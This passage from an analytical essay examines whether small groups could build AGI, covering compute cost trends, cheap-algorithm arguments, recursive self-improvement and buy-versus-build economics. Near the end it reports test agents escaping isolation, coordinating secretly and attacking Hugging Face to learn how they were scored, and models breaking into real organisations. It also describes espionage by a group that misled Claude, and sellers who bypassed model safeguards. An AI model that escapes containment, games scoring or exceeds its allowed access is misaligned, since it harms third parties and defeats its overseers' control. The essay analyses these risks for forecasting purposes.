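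The formula assumes that costs will keep falling at the rate they fell in the past. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one by one, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. These included the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Including published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the factor to less than 100. Extrapolating the trend found by Ho and colleagues in 2024 gives a factor of about 22,000 over roughly the same period.

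To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If the trend continues up to the larger runs of 2023, the total saving in compute is about 3,360-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets. The 3,360-fold figure is a long extrapolation, from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs above 10²².

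This is bad for hobbyists, but a builder with $10 million isn't working at a small scale in this sense. Trinity Large's final run, which probably cost $5 million to $10 million, used about 100 times as much compute as the 2023 runs in that extrapolation.

A different result in the same paper should worry that builder more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers, all using the same methods. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary transformers. Someone who wants to match a 2025 model cheaply can't benefit from the switch to transformers, because that model is already a transformer. He needs improvements that came after it, so the older estimates of g could be too optimistic for him. Scher's figures are less vulnerable to this problem, because he compared recent models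 with each other at fixed levels of ability.

### Post-training, running costs and chips

The estimates of g are also of little use for post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Scher assumed that post-training used under 10% of pretraining compute for most of his models, and named Grok 4 as an exception. For DeepSeek V3 it was about 0.2%. As this share grows, the wait depends more on how fast post-training gets cheaper. The only yearly figure for that in Epoch AI's survey is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

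Suppose post-training accounts for half the cost of a $500 million run, and its cost falls threefold each year while the cost of pretraining falls tenfold. The total then takes almost three years to fall to $10 million, compared with 1.7 years if all costs fell tenfold. By then pretraining costs only about $300,000, so the wait depends almost entirely on how fast post-training gets cheaper.

A builder also has to run the model. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as pretraining. For Trinity Large, that threshold is 51 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach it, but 100,000 copies would need four months.

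Running costs hardly matter to a malicious builder whose plan needs only a few copies of an AGI. Scher points to a study in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each, and argues that most bad actors could easily afford such sums. Running costs matter much more to someone who wants an AGI to replace a large workforce, or whose model has to think for a long time about each step. A model that is cheaper to train can also cost more to run. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

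Running costs are falling as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on the prices of open models, that better algorithms cut the cost of running them about threefold each year. It lists this beside the 8-month halving time from 2024 and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The figures are close but don't confirm each other, because one is for the price of running a model and another is for the compute needed to train it.

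All the rates in the table are for compute, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed would mean a 4.2-fold yearly fall in cost, and the wait would drop from 3.6 years to 2.7. Recent prices roughly fit the trend, but the evidence is thin because there are only two prices and one is an assumption. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an H800 in 2024, and Vergnes paid about $2.90 an hour in 2026 for a B200, which is a little more than twice as fast.

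A chip shortage can cancel this gain for a while. If demand raises rents by 40% in a year, the builder gets no benefit from that year's improvement in chips. If rents double, the wait at g = 3 grows by about eight months. He may also be unable to rent the chips at any price he can afford, since someone who wants 2,048 of them for a month is competing with companies that order 100,000 at a time.

### The unknown cost of the first AGI

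A builder can roughly estimate C for an existing model such as Grok 4, but not for AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but its method yields only an upper bound. To get something closer to a best guess, Epoch AI shrinks the whole range of estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOP by a fixed factor of 5/7, so the answer depends a good deal on judgement.

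Each tenfold increase in the cost of training the first AGI adds 2.1 years to the wait at g = 3 and ten months at g = 16. The wait starts when someone builds that first AGI. If it costs $50 billion to train, someone with $10 million waits almost eight years at the slower rate and about three at the faster one. By then, stronger systems may have changed what their AGI could do. If the first AGI costs $500 million, the waits are the 3.6 and 1.4 years in the table.

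## Could a few people get there by a cheaper method?

The waiting times worked out so far assume that an AGI will come from scaling up today's language models. Training one could become much cheaper if researchers find a kind of algorithm that needs far less compute, or if AI systems take over the research and improve the existing methods faster than people can.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

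In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a small AI project could overtake the rest of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought it could. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet chimpanzees have no science. He inferred that modest changes to a mind's design can greatly increase its ability. He argued that a machine able to redesign itself could make such changes one after another, and that a small team might own it before anyone else noticed.

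Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many small innovations in many places. Even the most inventive firms buy most of what they need from others, and rivals soon copy whatever those firms do better. He also believed intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge, which a lone project would have to gather or trade for like everyone else.

Language models fit parts of both views. A single training method produced systems that can handle law, chemistry and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a theory of many separate skills. But the method needed a huge amount of human writing and chips from a worldwide industry, and rivals often caught up with the leader within months, much as Hanson would have expected. This doesn't settle what would happen with a method that didn't need the writing or the chips.

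### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which somebody finds such a method. He regards the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats across about 100 million similar units. The whole design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm, much more powerful than those behind language models, must exist and that people could discover it.

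He expects this algorithm to need "frighteningly little" compute for training. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives one reason, that the amount of computation in the human brain is a good upper bound on what an AGI needs. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains how the forecaster Ajeya Cotra turned that idea into a training budget, by multiplying the brain's estimated speed by the length of a human upbringing:

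10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly less computation than the training run for Trinity Large used. It would take about 570,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.1 million, and a thousand chips would finish in under a month. If the brain does 100 times as much computation as assumed, the cost rises to about $110 million, which thousands of people could still pay. Cotra gave this way of estimating only 5% weight in her forecast.

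The research might also take little work. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to turn a system that seems irrelevant into superintelligence, an AI far better than people at figuring things out. A company the size of Arcee could do that much work in a year.

Byrnes expects so little work because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model imitates people, so pretraining gives it something like human understanding from the start. An algorithm that doesn't imitate has to work everything out from its own experience. For most of its development it would look worse than existing products and attract little attention. But whatever lets it reach human understanding should take it further with hardly any new research. He therefore thinks the first superintelligence will appear in a world much like today's, before anyone has deployed weaker versions.

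DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and went from random moves to beating the best existing program in a few hours. It learned so quickly partly because DeepMind used about 5,000 chips to generate games. Chess also has complete rules and a clear result at the end of each game, whereas someone testing a drug or a business plan may wait months for a result.

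### What the estimate leaves out

The $1.1 million would pay for one run of an algorithm that already works. Finding that algorithm could cost far more. A hundred full-length attempts would cost $110 million, and a thousand would cost $1.1 billion. Researchers normally avoid this expense by testing ideas on small models and dropping the bad ones early. But if Byrnes is right about the lack of warning, a good algorithm looks useless until it is nearly complete. That would hide the project from outsiders, but it would also make it hard to rule out bad algorithms with small tests.

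An adult's abilities come from upbringing as well as from 30 years of computation in the brain. Children learn from parents, books and other children, so even the correct algorithm might achieve little without a rich environment and people to imitate. Defenders of the brain argument answer that bright children work out a great deal without school, and that humanity had no teacher. Both points are true, but it took billions of people many thousands of years to build up what humanity knows.

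Past failures to find a better algorithm are only weak evidence that none exists. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, have roughly matched it but not clearly beaten it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without extracting a usable algorithm. But training runs that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime only recently became affordable, so earlier researchers might have had the right idea and been unable to tell.

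If a small group does find a cheaper method, a large laboratory that learned of it could copy it and run it with a thousand times the compute, as the performance effect would suggest. That is reassuring only if the laboratory has time to react. Byrnes expects two years at most between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and the small group need not publish those results.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* rates all scenarios of sudden takeoff as improbable, on the grounds that the arguments for them neglect the physics and engineering of computation. It concedes that these scenarios are the most obviously dangerous, because people might get only one try. The brain is evidence that a general intelligence can learn with modest compute, but much weaker evidence that 30 people could work out how.

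### Two cheap models from Sapient

Some claims of a cheap breakthrough are specific enough to test. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test of HRM by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, a drop on the high side of normal variation but still impressive for such a small model. Its brain-inspired design mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in its place without tuning, scored within about five percentage points. Much of the performance came from repeatedly feeding the model's answer back to it for correction,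 and from training on the worked examples for the same puzzles it would be tested on. HRM couldn't attempt a puzzle it hadn't seen in training.

Sapient then adapted the design to language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model of 1 billion parameters in 46 hours on 16 H100s, which costs $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. The model has a fast group of layers and a slow group, and runs them in a loop, with three fast updates for each slow one. Each token therefore gets about four times as much computation as it would in an ordinary model of that size. They compared it with open models that had used 96 to 432 times as much training compute, on tests including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems):

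| Model | Training compute, 10²¹ FLOP | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 1 billion parameters | 1 | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| The same, with Sapient's training method | 1 | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM-Text, 1 billion | 1 | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 162 | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 252 | 65.8% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 432 | 64.5% | 53.0% | 34.2% |

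The first three rows are the most useful, because those models used the same data and about the same compute. In Sapient's training method, unlike the usual one, the model learns to predict only the answers and can read the whole question at once instead of only from left to right. An ordinary transformer trained this way matched Llama 3.2 on MATH with 162 times less compute. The new design added about eight points, which is a useful gain but can't account for a hundredfold or greater reduction in compute.

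The training data probably account for much of those savings. Sapient trained only on questions with answers, not on ordinary web text. Most of its raw collection came from FLAN, which includes practice questions from several of the benchmarks in the paper. One of its mathematics sets, OpenMathInstruct-2, contains problems and solutions that the much larger Llama 3.1 405B generated, using the practice questions of GSM8K and MATH as examples. The $1,472 doesn't include the cost of the compute behind that larger model. Wang and colleagues checked whether the actual test questions had leaked into the training data, and found a significant effect on only one benchmark, under one of two settings. That check can't detect the benefit of training on very similar questions.

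The Indian Express reported that the model was developed at an estimated cost of about $1,500, but that figure covers a single training run, as does DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Training all 13 models the paper compares would have cost about $19,000 at the same rate.

HRM-Text is also very limited. On the model's download page, *HRM-Text-1B*, Sapient Intelligence warns that it isn't a chat assistant and is weak at programming because its training data included no code sets. For comparison, OpenAI reported 86% on MMLU for GPT-4 in 2023. The weights are public, but there seems to be no independent test of HRM-Text as thorough as the one ARC Prize ran on its predecessor. Sapient has reported no version above 1 billion parameters, so its advantage might grow or disappear at the size of Trinity Large. The results are good evidence that choosing data carefully makes small models much cheaper to train,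 but they give little reason to expect a cheap route to AGI.

### Agents that do the research

AI models can do some of the search for better algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model can find the next improvement sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. A small group would need the loop to work this way, because it can't easily get more of either.

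In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition for AI research, which in simplified notation is:

r × s × c > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The second factor, s, is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, c, is the number of points models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

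Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so r is roughly 1. Epoch AI's data give a c of about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if s is above 1/6.5, so one extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point, well short of 15%. They think even this is very likely too high, and METR's figure of a twofold speed-up would give about 4%.

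But the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% estimate would then be enough. That estimate is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true value to be rising. These numbers are too rough to tell with much confidence which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

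A lack of compute can stop the loop even if the agents are excellent. An agent might suggest a hundred changes to a training recipe, but testing each one requires training at least a small model, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T². A group with a tenth of its rival's compute could then reach at most a hundredth of its rival's maximum capability. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than that, though the advantage of transformers over LSTMs did grow with compute.

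Some improvements also have a limit. If software already uses half of a chip's peak speed, agents can at most double that. Small teams may have more room to improve. Trinity Large's run reached only about a tenth of peak speed, so agents that could bring a similar run up to the usual 30 to 50% would cut its cost by a factor of three to five, though they couldn't repeat that saving.

Agents seem better at this kind of engineering than at producing research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Anthropic's own tests were more favorable to agents. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do in AI research,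 up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This evidence is limited, since it consists of two case studies and one company's assessment of its own product.

### Does automation favour small groups?

Automation removes the need for staff but not for compute, so whether it favours small groups may depend on how short of staff they were beforehand. If research effort equals √(people × chips), a large laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 200,000 chips has an advantage of √(1,000 × 100), or about 316 to 1, over a lone researcher with 2,000 chips. Its advantage over a team of 30, also with 2,000 chips, is about 58 to 1.

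If agents replace all the researchers, and everyone runs agents in proportion to their chips, the laboratory's advantage becomes 100 to 1 in both cases. The lone researcher is then much less far behind than before, but the team of 30 is further behind, because it used to have more people per chip than the laboratory did. The formula is only a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute.

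Large laboratories have other advantages that the formula leaves out. They can use their best models internally before anyone else gets access, and the revenue from one model helps pay for the chips that train the next. A careless builder with a product can also use revenue to pay for more training, or raise money from investors as Mirendil has, but a malicious builder who keeps his system secret can't sell it to fund the next one.

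A builder who needs only a fixed level of AI ability reaches it sooner if agents speed up his research, even if they speed up a large laboratory's research more. Falling training costs help him in the same way.

Agents might also find the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. The large laboratories would probably get it first, since they can run the most agents. But if a full training run then cost about $1 million, the cost of compute would no longer keep many people out, and the number of possible builders would depend mostly on how long the laboratory that found the method could keep it secret.

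## Why would an actor with money buy AI rather than build it?

Few of the people who could afford to train a model like Trinity Large have tried. Perhaps the rest have no reason to, since vendors already sell most of what a rich person might want from an AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most actors want results, such as a profitable trading strategy or a new drug, and don't care about owning an AGI as such.
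2. Vendors deliver those results sooner and more cheaply than a home-made system would.
3. Buyers prefer systems that do as they are told, so they won't choose an uncontrolled AGI over an obedient service.
4. Demand for home-made, unsafe AGI is therefore small.

If 99.9% of the roughly 29,000 people worth at least $100 million would rather buy AI than build it, about 29 would not. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that private AGI projects will be rare much better than the conclusion that there will be none.

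### Drexler's services

The argument comes mainly from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Many people who worried about AI at the time pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. In Drexler's account, one of the services would be developing new services. Once the collection covered everything people wanted done, it would be as general as an AGI, although no single service would have to be.

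Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, and that economic and military competition reward results regardless of what kind of system produces them. A self-modifying agent would therefore be worth building only if it offered something that AI services can't, and he finds nothing that would justify the extra difficulty and risk. AI services also come from ordinary engineering, while most people think a self-modifying agent needs conceptual breakthroughs.

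He also gives a reason to expect services to be cheap. Tesla pools the experience of its self-driving cars, so N cars gather it N times as fast as one, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N of what it would be for a single car. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. A company that sells a language model to millions of customers has the same advantage over someone who trains a model for their own use.

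Drexler, however, mainly compares narrow AI services with open-ended agents. That distinction doesn't exactly match the one between buying and building, because a private builder could make a modest, narrow service and a vendor could sell an open-ended agent. Vendors now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, and one general model often does the translating, programming and planning. Drexler's case for services therefore doesn't by itself show that people will buy them.

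Drexler's conclusion was also more cautious than the fourth step above. He thought somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. AI services would make this easier, since a comprehensive range of them would include building a dangerous agent. He hoped that defenders would have used the same services to prepare by then.

### Do buyers want obedience?

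An investor who asks for a machine that makes money doesn't want it to stake his whole fortune on a bet he can't understand. He can often automate for speed without giving up control. In high-frequency trading, for example, people are too slow to approve each trade, but they can choose and test the strategy beforehand, so the software doesn't need to make its own plans.

That gets harder as the decisions become broader. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep him, and it ends up with one system that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. The owners let this happen because they don't want to pay for a human whose approval adds nothing, even though none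 of them wants a disobedient machine. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler at length, reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

An AI can also obey its buyer and still be unsafe for everyone else. A company might be happy with an agent that wins customers by sabotaging a rival's website, as long as nobody traces the attack.

Even a careless builder wants an obedient system as much as any customer does. He will buy from a vendor for that reason only if the vendor's system is more reliable than one he could build himself, or equally reliable and cheaper.

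### The break-even point

Suppose that the home-made model would be exactly as good as the one on sale. Building it then saves money only if:

F < N(p − c)

Let F be the cost of training a model, N the number of tokens the owner will use before the model is outdated, p the vendor's price per token, and c the owner's cost per token of running the model. The owner saves p − c on each token, so building costs less than buying only if N(p − c) is greater than F.

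If F is $20 million, as for Trinity Large, and the owner saves $5 per million tokens, he breaks even at 4 trillion tokens. A trading firm whose thousand analysts each used a million tokens every working day would take 16 years to use that many. If the firm ran a thousand AI agents day and night at 50 tokens a second each, it would take about two and a half years, or three months with ten thousand agents.

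So building can save money for someone who wants a very large workforce of AI agents. But the example favors building, because Trinity Large was well behind the frontier when Arcee released it, and a vendor would charge much less for a model of that quality than for its best one. If the owner wants to match a frontier model that cost $500 million to train, the break-even point rises to 100 trillion tokens. His ten thousand agents would need more than six years to use that many, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

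The $5 saving probably won't last either. Suppose the vendor charges $6 per million tokens at first and cuts the price to a third each year, which matches one estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce running costs. The owner still pays $1 per million to run his own model. After about 20 months the vendor charges $1 too, and the owner no longer saves anything. To recover $20 million by then, he would have to use about 11 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as the simple formula gives.

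Vendors can charge low prices because they spread fixed costs, such as training, across many customers. If a vendor sells 1,000 trillion tokens, a $500 million training run adds 50 cents to the cost of each million. Google said in October 2025 that its products processed about 1,300 trillion tokens in a month. For a lone owner who uses only 4 trillion tokens, the same training run adds $125 per million.

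The cost of safety testing is spread across tokens in the same way. If a vendor spends $50 million on testing, that comes to five cents per million tokens over 1,000 trillion tokens, but $12.50 per million over 4 trillion. This is probably the best reason to expect careless people to buy, because they won't pay much for safety and don't have to if they buy from a vendor.

The case for buying depends heavily on competition between vendors, which keeps the price close to what the service costs to provide. The first company with an AGI would have no competitors for a while and could charge far more. If building saved $500 per million tokens, $20 million of training would pay for itself after only 40 billion tokens, which a thousand agents would use in nine days. But building an equally good system for $20 million would be hard at that stage.

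The formula also assumes that the only alternative to building a model is paying a vendor. If somebody has published an equally good open-weight model, the owner can run that for roughly c, and training his own saves him nothing however many tokens he uses. Free models therefore weaken the case for pretraining even more than cheap services do, but no vendor supervises the people who run them.

### Bloomberg's experiment

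Bloomberg, which sells financial data, tried building its own model when commercial language models were new. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters that the company trained for about 53 days on 569 billion tokens, many from its own archive of financial documents. The team stopped after using about 80% of its data because the model was no longer improving on text it hadn't seen, even after they had three times lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

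The model beat the open models of the time on four of five public tests of financial language. On Bloomberg's private tests, in which models judged whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, it averaged 62 points against 36 for the next best model.

Bloomberg's model wasn't very expensive to train. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, estimates that training took 650,000 chip-hours and cost $2.67 million. If the model saved Bloomberg $5 per million tokens, the company would have recovered that cost after 534 billion tokens, or less than 2 million for each of the roughly 300,000 people who use its Terminal.

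But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg announced its model. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared the two on public tests, and included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
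| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on every task compared except finding names, although Bloomberg had trained its model specifically for finance. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this. They had to take BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, so nobody outside the company knows how GPT-4 would have done on the private tests, where BloombergGPT had its biggest lead over the open models. The small specialised models show that building can still be worthwhile for a narrow task such as sorting headlines, but a model that can do only that isn't dangerous.

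A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* reports that in April 2026 Wayne Barlow, who runs the Terminal's products, said BloombergGPT had been a research model and was "not used at all in any of our products". Those products use commercial models, open-weight models and some small models that Bloomberg builds itself. The company has more than 400 AI engineers, so lack of staff wasn't why it gave up on its large model. Its chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, told Fortune (2026) that its new AI agent sends each query to the cheapest model that can handle it reliably.

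Bloomberg's customers face a similar choice, because a Terminal costs about $30,000 per user each year and an AI could in principle do much of the same analysis. Edwards said that a few had tried this and found it harder than it looked, since they had to buy the data, check it, write their own tests and pay for the tokens. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Bloomberg's own experience supports him. The company took bond specialists, equity analysts and journalists away from their normal jobs to write and mark tests for its agent, and the price of a training run includes very little of that work.

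Agents also speed up some of this work. Fortune reports that Bloomberg used to need four and a half months to add a new data set and now needs two days. Customers who want to build their own system can use agents too.

### What other companies do

Character.AI, a chatbot company with millions of users, had a much larger N than most firms and had trained its own models from the start. It stopped trying to build leading models in 2024, after Google hired its founders. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training them had become "insanely expensive". Cursor, whose coding tool had been sending enormous numbers of requests to other companies' models, released its own model, Composer, in October 2025. This is roughly what the formula predicts for a company with a huge N and a narrow task.

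For *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. The companies had bought 76% of their AI applications, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest. Even the builders mostly wrote software around somebody else's model, so the share that trained one from scratch must be tiny. Open-weight models accounted for only 11% of the companies' use of language models, down from 19%. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, which sells API access, and these figures predate the open-weight models of 2026. But another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, found a similar shift towards buying in a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, and reported less need to adapt models because the standard ones had improved.

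This is good evidence about ordinary businesses, the group many careless builders would otherwise come from. But we can infer almost nothing from it about a billionaire who wants to own an AGI for prestige, because surveys include too few such people.

### What criminals and spies use

The evidence so far suggests that criminals rarely build their own models, although they might seem to have more reason to than other buyers, because vendors forbid what they want to do. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) studied 212 criminal services built on language models and identified eight underlying models. The sellers had either used open-weight models with few restrictions or bypassed the safeguards of commercial ones, neither of which required pretraining.

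Products sold as custom criminal AIs are often existing models under another name. The seller of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, said he had adapted GPT-J, an open-weight model that was already two years old. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

State-linked groups have far more money and have made similar choices. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since early 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It said some were linked to governments and that the networks mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. The next month, Google described malware linked to Russian military intelligence that sent requests to an open-weight model from Alibaba. The operators used a copy on Hugging Face's servers instead of running the model themselves.

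In November 2025, Anthropic reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, its commercial model, for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each operation. The operators had misled the model about the purpose of its work. The model sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

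If the account is right, a state-backed group chose Claude, a foreign company's model, over the capable open-weight models that Chinese companies gave away. Presumably Claude was better at the job or easier to set up. But using Claude also allowed Anthropic to notice the activity, close the accounts over about ten days and warn the victims.

The break-even formula leaves this cost out. If q is the chance that a vendor discovers the plan and L is what discovery would cost the buyer, building becomes worthwhile when:

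F < N(p − c) + qL

The chance of exposure, q, is close to zero for a law-abiding trading firm. If a group has a 20% chance of exposure and would lose $100 million from it, the expected loss, qL, is $20 million. Avoiding that loss would justify training a model like Trinity Large, even if the group saved nothing on tokens. But the group could avoid the same risk for far less money by downloading a model, so high values of q and L are a stronger reason to leave the vendor than to pretrain.

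This evidence has two limits. Vendors mostly see people who use their own services, so their reports would miss a group that had quietly trained its own model. Also, most of these actors wanted money or information, and existing models were good enough for that. Someone planning mass killing would face much stricter refusals and might be less willing to risk discovery.

### Is the product on sale safe?

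Even if nearly everyone buys AI rather than building it, this makes the world safer only if vendors sell something safer than their customers would have built. Ngo doubts that the services model guarantees this. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

He thinks weak services will lose for several reasons. Many tasks don't split neatly into parts. When he wrote his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote them up. Different tasks also draw on the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system. And if a company combines many narrow services, something has to decide which to use and when.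 That overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans, which are the properties that make an agent dangerous.

Drexler answers that engineers can test components separately, limit what information each receives and have independent systems check one another's work. He also admits that a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for more research on preventing this.

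Something like that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and it took OpenAI until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

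Ten days later, on 30 July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These cases support the first half of Ngo's dilemma, since two of the richest and most experienced laboratories failed to contain their own systems. They also count against relying on separate agents to check one another, although Drexler had in mind diverse, independent systems, not 1,200 agents from one company in one test. The cases are weaker evidence about what customers receive, because the laboratories had asked the models to attack computers, which most customers never do, and companies usually add safeguards before they sell a model.

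The case for buying requires only that vendors be safer than a small team building its own AI. A team of 30 running the same tests would have fewer people than OpenAI to design the isolation and read the logs. It might never learn that its agents had escaped isolation, or might decide not to disclose it. But its model would probably be weaker than OpenAI's and could do less damage outside. A customer who buys the strongest model therefore gets better safeguards along with a system that is more dangerous if they fail.

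The customer can also undo some of the vendor's safety work. The trading firm that would have skipped six months of testing on its own AGI may give a bought agent access to its bank accounts and turn off the requests for confirmation because they slow the agent down. But because the firm bought the agent, the vendor can still see the agent's requests, shut it off, and correct the fault for every other customer at once.

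## When does buying fail to give an actor what it wants?

A careless customer is safer when the vendor can monitor the bought agent and shut it off, but some people won't accept that much outside control over a system they depend on. Someone who rejects one vendor will usually try another, or download an open-weight model, before paying for a training run, because both options are cheaper. A reason for not buying therefore leads someone to train a model only if the other vendors and the free models don't meet their needs either.

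### When the vendor refuses

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public with its advanced hacking abilities blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that shortly before the release in September 2026, only a small group of "alpha testers" had full use of those abilities. The group included the U.S. government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Vendors block such abilities by training the model to decline dangerous requests and by running classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop the suspicious ones. A vendor can sell the same model to different customers with more or fewer blocks. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying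 Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

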